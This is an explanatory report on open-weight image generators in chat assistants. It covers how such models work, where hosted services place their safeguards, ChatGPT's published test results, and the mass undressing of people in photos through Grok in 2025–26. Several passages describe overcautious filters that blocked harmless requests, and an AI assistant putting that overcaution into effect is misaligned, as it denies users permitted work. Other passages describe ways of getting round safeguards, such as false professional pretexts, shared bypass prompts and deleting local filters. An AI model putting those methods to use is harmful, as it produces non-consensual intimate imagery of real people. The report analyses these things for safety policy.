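# Open-weight image generators in chat assistants: misuse, safeguards and release decisions

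## What open-weight image generators are and how they reached chat assistants

An image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The model stores what it learns in training in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers saved in a set of files. A model has open weights if its developer publishes those files for download. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run, alter and share the model. Developers of closed-weight models keep the files and let others use the model only through a service.

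Many people use image generators only through a chat assistant, a general-purpose conversational product built on a language model, such as ChatGPT, Grok or Qwen Chat. The assistant passes the request to a generator, which another company may have built. Open-weight image models reached a wide audience with Stable Diffusion in 2022. In August 2024, a team that had worked on Stable Diffusion launched the German company Black Forest Labs with a family of models called FLUX.1 (Move the Needle, *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation*, 2026). The same month, Elon Musk's company xAI connected FLUX.1 to Grok.

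### From prompt to picture

Most current generators have three main parts. FLUX.2 [klein], a small model that Black Forest Labs published in January 2026, is a convenient example because its download stores the parts in separate folders.

The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. In the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 [klein], this encoder is itself a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, according to mlx-community's *FLUX.2-klein-4B-bf16*, a conversion of the model for Apple computers. The file listing in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-4B* gives the encoder's size as 8.05 GB, about the same as the part that makes the picture.

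The second part, a large neural network, works on a compressed image instead of pixels. For a picture 1,024 pixels on a side, the compressed image is a grid of numbers measuring only 64 by 64. The network starts from a grid of random noise and removes the noise over several steps, guided by the encoded prompt. The third part, a decoder, then expands the finished grid into pixels.

The training explains why this works. Engineers take a compressed training image z and a grid of random noise ε, and mix them:

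x = (1 − t)·z + t·ε

Here t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the encoded caption, and must output ε − z, the direction that leads from the image to the noise. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error of that output over a huge number of captioned images. To make a new picture, the software starts at t = 1 with fresh noise and moves a little way against the predicted direction, again and again, until t reaches 0. (This is the "rectified flow" recipe, which FLUX.2 [klein] uses. Older diffusion models mix in the noise somewhat differently.)

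The generator works in steps because at pure noise every picture that fits "a dog on a beach" is still possible, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of them all, which is a blur. After a short step, the grid holds faint traces of one particular layout, so the next prediction averages over fewer candidates. Each step takes time, so developers also train "distilled" versions that need fewer of them. The 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 [klein] needs four, according to The Decoder's *flux 2 small brings ai image generation and editing*.

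Many recent models can also edit a photograph, which the user supplies with the instruction and the network receives as additional input. Developers often put another language model in front of the system to lengthen the prompt. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) describes this for Krea 2, an open-weight model from the American company Krea. The model learned from long, dense captions, but people type short, vague prompts, so Krea trained a "prompt expander" on top of open-source language models. A chat assistant can also expand prompts.

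Some models are built differently. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 is autoregressive: it generates an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, as a language model generates a sentence. Pandaily's *Tencent Hunyuan Image 3.0* (2025) describes it as a single system for understanding and generating images. The HiDream-O1 family, from another Chinese company, processes text and raw pixels in one network, without a separate encoder and decoder.

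### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it produces. The examples might show a retailer's products, an illustrator's style or one person's face. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights, and a full fine-tune leaves the user with a new copy of the entire model.

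A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter gets much of the effect of full fine-tuning with a far smaller file. Training leaves the original weights unchanged and produces only a correction to add to them. For example, a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of learning a new table of that size, the adapter learns two smaller ones, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the model then runs with W + BA. Together, B and A hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. At that ratio, an adapter for a network of 5.6 billion parameters would take up roughly 90 MB, small enough to email in a few pieces.

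People publish adapters separately from the models they modify, on model hubs such as Hugging Face and Civitai, and one adapter can often serve several related models. Krea planned for this by releasing an unpolished base model, Krea 2 Raw, alongside the fast Krea 2 Turbo. *AI圖像生成再進化* (葉, 2026) reports that adapters trained on Raw work directly in Turbo. The behaviour of a downloaded system therefore depends on both the model and any files its user has added, which the original developer may have played no part in making.

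### Open weights are not the same as open source

The press and many developers use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably, but an open-source model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Stricter definitions also require the training code and a proper account of the data. Many models that anyone can download don't meet even the licence requirement.

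Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 is accurately described as "open weights", although TechNode covered its release under the headline *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). The weights are on Hugging Face, but Alibaba dropped the permissive Apache 2.0 licence of the earlier Qwen-Image, a change reported in the French article *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1*. Qwen lists the faster Turbo version under a research licence.

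Models in the same family can differ in whether they are open, so knowing that a product uses "FLUX" is not enough to tell whether the public could have downloaded its model. *Out of the Black Forest*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes three versions of FLUX.1. FLUX.1 [pro] had closed weights and a price of about 5.5 US cents per image. FLUX.1 [dev], a distillation of [pro] with 12 billion parameters, was free to download for non-commercial use. FLUX.1 [schnell] was open under the Apache 2.0 license.

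Some releases fall between open and closed. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026) offers the company's newest model through a paid service but announces no public download. It also invites companies to license FLUX weights, which they can fine-tune and run on their own machines.

Licences can also set conditions on users' conduct. Krea's requires all users, large or small, to put technical measures in place against several kinds of output, including non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCII here means sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. CSAM includes synthetic images where the law treats them as such. Consent is irrelevant to whether an image is CSAM, and in some jurisdictions an image is illegal even if the child in it never existed.

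### Three ways to connect an image model to a chat

How much a safeguard can do depends more on whose computer runs the model than on the model itself. On a hosted service, the model runs on the servers of the deployer, meaning whoever runs a model and offers it to users, so the deployer can check every prompt and picture. If the model runs on a private machine, only the user can check anything. Three arrangements follow.

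In one, a hosted assistant calls another company's image service. The user talks to company A, whose assistant sends a prompt to company B, whose servers return a picture, and either company can refuse. Grok-2 in August 2024 is the best-known possible example, but the evidence is limited. xAI's announcement, as quoted in heise online's *xAI releases Grok-2 with controversial image generation*, mentions a collaboration with Black Forest Labs and "their Flux.1 model". Flux.1 is a family of models, and the quote doesn't specify which one Grok used or whose servers ran it. Grok's image feature was for paying subscribers, so [dev], which has a non-commercial licence, is unlikely without a separate deal. [pro] and [schnell] both remain possible. The difference matters for the argument over open weights because, if Grok was calling [pro], the controversial pictures that users posted within hours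 came from a closed model with loose rules and not from the family's downloadable models.

In another arrangement, a hosted assistant runs a model whose weights the public can also download. In December 2025, according to VentureBeat, Alibaba added Qwen-Image-2512 to its own assistant, Qwen Chat, and published the weights under the Apache 2.0 license on Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. Alibaba could filter requests made through Qwen Chat, but not those made by people running a downloaded copy. Alibaba has since released image models without public weights, and Qwen Chat may well now use one of them.

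In the remaining arrangement, a user runs a language model and an image model on their own computer and connects them, so that the language model writes the prompt and the image model generates the picture. Running the image model takes no special skill. ComfyUI, a free program for running image models locally, supported FLUX 3 Image Klein from the day of its release, and Hugging Face's page for Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo links to two desktop apps that can load it. To the user, this feels much like Grok or Qwen Chat, except that no company sees the request and the user can delete any filter that comes with the software.

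### The leading open models in late 2026

The most useful public comparison is Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. Visitors choose between two pictures made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and the site turns their votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In late September 2026 the top open-weight model was Qwen-Image-2.1, in 18th place with 1,035 points. Every model above it had closed weights, and the leader, a version of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, had 1,195. On the usual Elo scale, that 160-point gap means voters would prefer OpenAI's picture about seven times in ten. Ideogram 4.0, in its higher-quality setting, and FLUX.2 [dev] ranked below Qwen, with 1,011 and 1,000 points.

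FLUX 3 Image Klein followed on 15 October. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) introduces a 5.6-billion-parameter model that generates pictures, edits them and combines up to ten reference images. In the company's internal tests, it beat the larger open models, including Qwen-Image-2.1 and Krea 2. The public leaderboard allows a rough check of that result. The company puts Klein 91 Elo points above its predecessor, the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein], which had 941 points on the leaderboard. If that gain carried over, Klein would score about 1,032, level with Qwen-Image-2.1 rather than ahead of it, but it might not carry over because the voters and prompts differ. It seems safe to call Klein one of the best open models, and the smallest of them.

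These rankings become outdated quickly. HunyuanImage 3.0 led a rival leaderboard, LMArena, in October 2025, ahead of Google's closed model of the time, but a year later it was 76th at Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis ranked NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super first among open models earlier in 2026, but ninth by September. New releases do not explain all of that drop, since FLUX.2 [dev], released in November 2025, moved from below Cosmos3-Super to above it, so gaps of ten or twenty points deserve little weight.

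More consistently, developers publish the weights of one model and keep those of a better one private. Alibaba released Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro in July 2026 without public weights. It scored 53 points higher than Qwen-Image-2.1, whose weights Alibaba published two months later.

The main hardware requirement is video memory, the memory on the graphics card. Each parameter takes two bytes in the usual 16-bit format, so Klein's image network needs 11.2 GB. Storing each parameter in one byte halves that to 5.6 GB but may reduce quality. A compressed build of Klein runs on NVIDIA gaming cards with as little as 8 GB. These parameter counts exclude the text encoder, and according to Move the Needle, the actual requirement also depends on the user's setup. Larger models need much more memory, as the University of Virginia's *image generation guide* shows for FLUX.2. For Qwen-Image-2.1, the available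 figure is its speed on one particular card, reported by Martindale (2026) in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*.

| Open-weight model | Published | Image network | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | October 2026 | 5.6 billion parameters | from 8 GB of video memory, compressed | Black Forest Labs |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | 7 billion | under 30 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 | Martindale |
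| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | January 2026 | 4 billion | about 13 GB, or 6 GB compressed | University of Virginia |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 32 billion | about 64 GB, or 18–20 GB compressed | University of Virginia |

The RTX 3090 is a gaming card from 2020. On an RTX 4070, a mid-range card from 2023, the distilled version of Klein makes a picture of about one megapixel in just under nine seconds.

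## How an assistant turns a request into a picture, and where it can be stopped

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a friend to a chat assistant and asks for a birthday card that shows her on a beach. On a hosted service, the request usually passes through a language model, the image generator and one or more safety classifiers, which are separate models that judge whether a prompt or an image breaks the rules. The deployer can stop the request at several points, but can't fully know the user's intent at any of them.

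ChatGPT is the best example to follow, because OpenAI has published both a description of its checks and some test results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers the version from September 2026. (A newer one came out on 4 November, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).)

### From the message to the finished file

The assistant's language model receives the conversation, including the photo, and can refuse before anything else runs. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) lists such refusals as one defence, alongside blocking prompts and finished pictures. No other step has as much context. If the user wrote earlier that the friend must never find out about the picture, the language model can take that into account, while a classifier that receives only the final prompt cannot. But the model's refusals come from training rather than a fixed rule, so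 a small change of wording can change the answer, and users can also argue with it.

If the language model accepts the request, it often rewrites it in more detail. "Her on a beach" becomes a paragraph about the light, the sand, the cake and the lettering, much like the output of Krea's prompt expander. Rewriting can help the next check by replacing hints and slang with plain description. It can also remove any sign in the text that a person is real, for example by changing "my friend Anna" to "a woman with short dark hair".

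A rewrite can also make the request safer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares the standard mode with a "thinking" mode trained to turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones. When both modes received the same prompts, written to draw out forbidden pictures, 22.0 per cent of the standard mode's pictures broke the rules before any filtering, against 6.7 per cent in thinking mode. Because of the rewriting, some people with legitimate requests probably get a tamer picture than they wanted and never learn why.

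Next, a classifier checks the prompt and the uploaded photo. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a typical stand-alone classifier, which other companies can use for free. It accepts text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus an overall flag. Each flag depends on a threshold. If the deployer lowers it, the classifier catches more abuse but also blocks more medical diagrams, life drawings and beach photos.

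OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes two tools for checking uploads that may be CSAM. Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of the file with the fingerprints of known abuse images, so it is reliable for images already on the list but cannot detect new ones. For new images, OpenAI uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to estimate from the picture itself whether it is CSAM.

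Safeguards need to check the photo and the text together. A holiday portrait is harmless, and so is a request for swimwear, but the combination may be an attempt to undress a real person. OpenAI's list of safeguards for Images 2.5 includes analyzing input images and prompts together to find malicious edits. The list for Images 2.0, five months earlier, did not include this.

Little good evidence exists on how often these checks refuse legitimate requests. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that, after an August update, Google's Gemini app blocked harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a text format. Users blamed filters that react to single words. One tester argued that the same filters still missed explicit images. The complaints mostly concern text, and the site exists to document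 AI's downsides, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

Then the generator runs. Unless its developer has built limits into the weights, it draws whatever the encoded prompt describes. A deployer can check a picture even before the generator finishes it. In the recipe from the previous section, the network's output v is an estimate of ε − z, the difference between the noise and the clean image. The software can therefore compute a best guess at the clean image at any step:

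z ≈ x − t·v

While the model generates a picture, the assistant can decode the model's current guess at the final result and pass it to a classifier. Early guesses are blurry and late ones are almost the finished picture, so this mainly saves computing time on requests that the final check would have blocked anyway, and it saves little when the model needs only four steps.

The final check examines the finished picture. Clever wording is less effective against this check because the classifier can judge the picture regardless of the prompt. It also catches accidents, such as unrequested nudity. But it can't detect consent, because a picture of a woman in a bikini looks the same whether she or a stranger asked for it. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) relays a WIRED report that people were using the Google and OpenAI chatbots to turn photos of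 fully clothed women into bikini pictures, often without the women's consent. A nudity filter would let most of these pictures through.

Sometimes a safeguard fails because of its rules, not its classifier. The Guardian tested chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI on simulated portraits, and Tech Times' *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that several removed the women's head coverings while refusing some requests to remove a dress. A more accurate nudity classifier would not catch these edits, because a portrait of a woman without her hijab contains no nudity. The edited picture may still be a serious violation for a woman who wears one.

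Before delivery, the deployer can mark the picture as AI-made. OpenAI attaches provenance metadata, a signed record of how the image was made, and adds a watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels. These marks don't prevent misuse, but if they survive they can help other people identify the picture later. The deployer can also keep looking for patterns of misuse after delivery. OpenAI describes suspending accounts over repeated misuse, though in the part of the card about biological risks.

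### One model or two

So far the language model and the generator have been separate, and the language model has called the generator as a tool. This gives the deployer an obvious place for a check, because a written prompt passes from one to the other. The deployer can read, log or block the prompt, or send it to a different generator. The weakness is that the generator receives only the prompt and any attached images.

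In a unified design, one model handles language and also produces all or most of the image. In 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E, a separate diffusion model, with image generation inside GPT-4o. Unlike DALL·E, OpenAI said, the new generator is an autoregressive model "natively embedded within ChatGPT". Such a model can draw on the whole conversation when making a picture, so it can keep a character's face the same across ten messages. It may also refuse more sensibly, because the same network holds what it learned about harmful requests in text.

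A unified model may deprive the deployer of a convenient checkpoint, because it doesn't have to write a prompt in plain language before it draws. Its intermediate steps can be image tokens, numbers that stand for patches of the picture, which a text classifier can't read. The deployer then has to check what goes into the model, meaning the conversation and the uploads, and the finished picture that comes out. OpenAI kept both kinds of check when it moved to GPT-4o's unified design.

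Some open-weight models fall in between. The DeepLearning.AI article *Refining Words in Pictures* describes how GLM-Image, from the Chinese company Z.ai, works in two stages. First, a 9-billion-parameter network that Z.ai fine-tuned from one of its language models produces about 256 tokens that set out the layout, then 1,000 to 4,000 more that fill in smaller patches. A 7-billion-parameter diffusion decoder then turns the second set of tokens into a picture.

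GLM-Image contains a language model, but it takes in a prompt, with or without a picture, and returns an image. A company offering it in a chat would probably put an ordinary assistant in front of it, which would restore the written prompt as a point where requests can be checked. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 is a single system, so it is closer to the unified design.

Whether the assistant and the generator are separate models matters more once a user has downloaded them. If they are separate, the user can bypass the assistant's refusals by sending prompts straight to the generator. In a unified model, any refusals the developer trained in are part of the same weights that draw the picture, so removing them takes further work, such as fine-tuning.

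### What gets past ChatGPT's checks

OpenAI tested the Images 2.5 safeguards as a complete system, using prompts it wrote to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader recorded whether the system made a harmless picture, blocked the request or the picture, or would have shown the user a picture that broke the rules. The table gives the results for Sunburst, the more precise of the two models in the release.

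| Type of prompt | Harmless picture | Blocked | Rule-breaking picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

The faster model, Flare, showed a forbidden picture for 1.41 per cent of prompts, and the older Images 2.0 did so for 1.64 per cent. OpenAI found none of the differences in this column statistically significant, so Flare's lower rate may be due to chance.

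The headline figure of about one per cent makes the filters look a little better than they are, because in most of these tests the model produced a harmless picture from a harmful prompt and the filters had nothing to stop. Excluding those cases leaves 22.99 per cent of the tests. Harmful pictures got through in 1.09 per cent of all tests, which is nearly one in twenty of those that remain. The same calculation gives a miss rate of about one in 170 for sexual prompts and more than one in five for prompts about wrongdoing. The true miss rates may be higher still, since some of the blocked requests might have produced harmless pictures.

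ChatGPT usually responded to political or extremist prompts by drawing something acceptable, but it blocked nearly nine in ten sexual prompts. For sexual prompts, it depends more than in any other category on checks around the generator, which a person running a downloaded model can leave out.

Some of these percentages are based on very few pictures. The card doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193. If so, Sunburst let through one picture and Images 2.0 let through four. The perfect score on extremism fits a set of only 39 prompts. OpenAI gives no separate figure for deepfakes and counts compromising depictions of real people under "other", together with religious satire and several unrelated things. The card also doesn't report how often legitimate requests were refused, so it's impossible to tell how much the safeguards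 behind the low miss rates hinder ordinary users.

A fixed set of prompts also can't adapt the way a determined person can. In October 2026, researchers still obtained nude images from OpenAI and Google models, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica report.

### What layered checks can and can't do

Small error rates matter because assistants generate so many images. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that the company's models were generating more than 3 billion images a week, including those requested through other companies' products. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those requests are abusive. If, for illustration, each image is one request and 1 in 10,000 is abusive, there would be more than 300,000 abusive requests a week.

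Now suppose that one check catches 95 per cent of the abusive requests and another catches 90 per cent. If their errors are independent, the second check catches 90 per cent of whatever the first one missed:

300,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1,500

If the second check misses everything that the first one missed, it adds nothing, and 15,000 get through. The catch rates are the same in both cases. Only the overlap between the errors has changed, and it makes a tenfold difference. (By November, OpenAI was reporting 4 billion images a week, which would raise all these figures by a third.)

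Real checks fall somewhere between independent errors and complete overlap. In the Images 2.0 results for standard mode, the grader found 685 pictures that broke the rules. The image check caught 87.3 per cent of them and the prompt check caught 77.2 per cent. About 20 would have escaped both checks if the errors were independent, and 87 if they overlapped completely. The actual number was 27, much closer to independence, so the second check was well worth having on these prompts.

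In thinking mode the two checks were even closer to independent, but each was weaker. The image check caught 76.9 per cent of the forbidden pictures and the prompt check only 47.8 per cent. Together they missed 12.5 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent in standard mode. A plausible reason is that the model had already turned the blatant requests into something harmless, and what remained was harder to recognise. Still, in both modes a little under 0.9 per cent of all the pictures broke the rules and escaped both checks.

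Checks are less likely to be independent when they come from the same supplier. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for finding new CSAM, and most of the platforms that disclose an outside supplier use Thorn's or Google's. If two companies in a chain, or two steps within one company, use the same classifier, an image that gets past the first check will probably get past the second.

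Abusers also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.09 per cent chance of success, at least one of fifty attempts would succeed about 42 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone who learns from each refusal may succeed more often. Deployers have good reason to watch accounts as well as single requests, because a long series of blocked attempts is much easier to notice than a single successful one.

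The same volume of requests also makes it hard to avoid refusing legitimate ones. If the checks wrongly blocked one legitimate request in a thousand, they would block about 3 million a week, compared with fewer than 300,000 abusive requests correctly blocked. Only about one in eleven blocked requests would be abusive. A deployer that tightened its filters to catch the last 1,500 abusive requests could easily annoy another million people.

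### What a conversation adds

A bare image generator takes one prompt and returns one picture, but in a chat, the meaning of a request can depend on much earlier messages. Suppose a user asks for help writing a news article about a bridge collapse that never happened, and several messages later asks for a photo to go with it. A picture of a collapsed bridge breaks no rule, and only the earlier messages show that it is for a hoax, so a check on the prompt or the picture alone would miss the problem. OpenAI says its monitor for Images 2.5 covers all the text and images that the image tool receives, which may not include the whole conversation.

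Repeated edits cause a similar problem. A user can upload a photo and change it in small steps until it becomes a picture the system would have refused to make from the original in one step. Each edit may look trivial compared with the previous picture, so a deployer has to keep the first upload and compare the latest picture with it. Such sequences used to be harder because image quality declined with each edit. OpenAI promotes Images 2.5 partly by saying that new edits now build on earlier ones without degrading the picture. This helps designers, but it also helps people who misuse photos of an ex-partner. The published safety results include no separate figures for repeated edits or long conversations.

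The assistant also supplies skill. Image generators used to work best for people who could write long, specific prompts, and this kept some casual misuse clumsy. OpenAI says that Images 2.0, in thinking mode, can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a well-researched picture. A person who wants a convincing fake document no longer has to know what the real one looks like. Rewriting the prompt can also make a request harmless, as the drop from 22.0 to 6.7 per cent shows, so the effect depends on how the developer trained the rewriting model.

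Users also share prompts with one another. Mwende describes a Reddit thread, since deleted, where people traded techniques for getting sexual images out of Gemini. ChatGPT now lets users publish a picture together with its prompt, so that others can apply the prompt to their own photos. Most people will use this feature for things like 1980s-style portraits, but if one skilled user writes a prompt that gets past the checks, others can reuse it, at least until OpenAI notices.

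### What disappears when the weights run elsewhere

This section has so far described a service that one company controls entirely. The next table shows who can carry out each step in the three arrangements from the previous section.

| Step | Company A's assistant calls company B's service | A company hosts a model with public weights | Everything runs on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the language model | A | the company | depends on the language model the user picks |
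| Rewriting the prompt | A, and perhaps B | the company | the user's language model |
| Check on prompt and upload | A, B or both | the company | only if the user installs one |
| Check on the finished picture | A, B or both | the company | only if the user keeps one |
| Marks | A, B or both | the company | only if the user leaves them on |
| Watching accounts for patterns | A, and B in part | the company | nobody |

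When two companies share the work, every step can remain in place, but each company may rely on the other to catch misuse. Company A, which runs the assistant, has the conversation. Company B, which runs the image generator, may receive only a prompt and a photo, and may not be able to tell A's users apart. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* urges developers who build on its models to work out early how people could misuse their products, especially products with uploads or image editing. B can withdraw the service from a careless partner if its model has closed weights, but if the weights are public, A can download them and continue without B's checks.

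A company that hosts a model with public weights, as Alibaba did in Qwen Chat, can run every check that OpenAI runs. Another company that downloads the same weights and offers the model to the public is also a deployer, but it starts with none of those checks. It can build a careful system, use a free classifier such as OpenAI's, or do nothing, and users of its website may be unable to tell which it chose.

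On a private machine, every remaining check is optional. For example, Stable Diffusion's image filter is a separate model, which CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* describes as an image-identification model derived from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The generator can make pictures without the filter, so a user who leaves it out gets the same pictures as before, with none blocked. A safeguard that the user can't simply leave out has to be in the generator's own weights.

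When the pipeline runs locally, it keeps far more of its useful parts than its protective ones. A local language model can still expand a clumsy request into a detailed prompt, and FLUX 3 Image Klein can still edit an uploaded photo repeatedly. The user can make thousands of attempts without putting an account at risk. The main remaining limits are the hardware and the quality of the model.

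## What happened when Grok made and posted images

xAI runs Grok as a hosted service, so it can apply every check that OpenAI applies to ChatGPT. Twice it released an image feature with loose checks and tightened them after an outcry. In August 2024, users of Grok-2 made violent, infringing and political fakes with FLUX.1 from Black Forest Labs. In December 2025 and January 2026, people on X, Elon Musk's social network, used Grok to undress people in photos.

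The second episode involved a different generator. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a DeepLearning.AI article, identifies it as Aurora, xAI's own model. Aurora has no known public download, so its weights were probably closed, though I found no direct confirmation from xAI. Either way, people on X used it through xAI's servers, not a downloaded copy.

### FLUX in Grok, August 2024

Grok-2's image feature had some limits, according to early tests collected in Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits*. Grok seemed to block at least some nudity, and Business Insider couldn't get pictures of certain crimes, including a bank robbery and a break-in at the US Capitol. But The Guardian got pictures of Kamala Harris and Taylor Swift in lingerie, and an intelligence analyst got pictures of Musk carrying out mass shootings. The analyst also found that falsely claiming a professional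 reason could get violent pictures past the filters. Pictures of copyrighted characters such as Mickey Mouse were easy to make.

A system that refuses to draw a bank robbery but draws a massacre probably relies on an incomplete list of forbidden subjects. Neither xAI nor Black Forest Labs seems to have explained which of them ran which filters. Axios attributed the lack of guardrails to Black Forest Labs, but that can only partly explain it, because xAI could have blocked prompts and images itself.

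By 16 August the German broadcaster n-tv was reporting new limits, according to the OECD's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Generates Controversial Images on X* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The speed suggests a change to the filters around the model, since retraining it would normally take longer. Musk responded publicly to the criticism by calling Grok "the most fun AI in the world".

Grok's connection to a social network was new, but few observers thought the ability to make such pictures was. Axios noted that dozens of free generators would already produce violent or pornographic images, and heise online noted that people could try FLUX.1 outside Grok. *Musk’s new Grok upgrade allows X users to create largely uncensored AI* quotes the AI commentator Ethan Mollick, who wrote that FLUX in Grok was very good at making fake photographs of real people and "sending them right to Twitter".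 He also asked whether the pictures had watermarks. Fortune (2024) raised concerns about the US election, then three months away, because many people used X for political news and its owner was campaigning for Donald Trump.

Nobody seems to have counted the pictures, so what remains from August 2024 is a set of striking examples and no rate of misuse.

### The editing feature, December 2025

People had been using Grok to undress women in photos for months before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery, cites a 404 Media report on the practice from May 2025. Common Sense Media (2026), an American child-safety group, dates the use of Grok's public account for sexual deepfakes to that summer.

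Musk wanted fewer limits on Grok's images. In October he complained that competitors "do better deep fakes", according to NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*. CNN later reported that at a meeting before the surge he had expressed frustration about the restrictions, according to the newsletter Indicator.

In late December, X gave users a one-click tool for editing any picture posted on the network. The tool was free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Use rose sharply on 29 December. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

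In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted Grok's public images using data from an analytics company. They found 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, about fourteen times as many. At the peak, Grok made nearly 600,000 images a day, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. Musk's post surely helped, but the editing button was only days old, so it's hard to say how much of the rise the post caused.

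The first replies came from the chatbot. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a post from the Grok account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The account produces text in answer to users' prompts, so its apology is weak evidence of what xAI's engineers were doing. Musk himself said on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

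On 9 January (8 January in some American reports), X limited image-making by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying subscribers.

### How many images there were

The best-known estimate is about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

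Others measured Grok's sexualised images differently. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a slightly earlier period. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake analyst, ran a program that downloaded every image reply from Grok during one hour each day, then used software to detect nudity or undress. NBC News published her highest reported count, 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 7 January, in *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*.

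| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | about 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | random 20,000 of 4.6 million, from 29 December to 8 January | photorealistic people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
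| Oh, in NBC News | Grok's image replies in one hour on 7 January | nudity or undress | 7,751 |

The Center's arithmetic is simple. Its software flagged 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images, and the researchers applied that share to the total:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a random sample that large, chance could shift the result by only about 30,000 images either way. The software's errors matter more. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that were sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that were flagged), was 95 per cent. Correcting the estimate would mean multiplying it by precision and dividing it by recall. If both were 95 per cent, the errors would cancel out. But the F1 score would be the same with perfect recall and about 90 per cent precision, or the reverse, so the true total could be anywhere from about 2.7 to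 3.3 million.

The definition is a bigger problem for estimating how many people Grok undressed, because it counted an ordinary picture of an adult in a swimsuit as sexualised. The Center didn't collect the prompts or the original photos, so it couldn't tell whether the person had consented, whether the original was already revealing, or whether Grok had edited a photo at all. Some of the pictures were certainly consensual, since Indicator noticed adult content creators asking Grok to undress them in their own photos to attract attention. The 3 million pictures therefore shouldn't be described as 3 million victims, or even as 3 million pieces of NCII.

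The figure for children is extrapolated from 101 images, each representing about 231 on X. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Reviewers checked these images by hand and kept only those in which the person was clearly under 18, so the estimate may be low. The definition included swimwear, so the figure is not a count of CSAM. According to Holyrood, 29 of the 101 images were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

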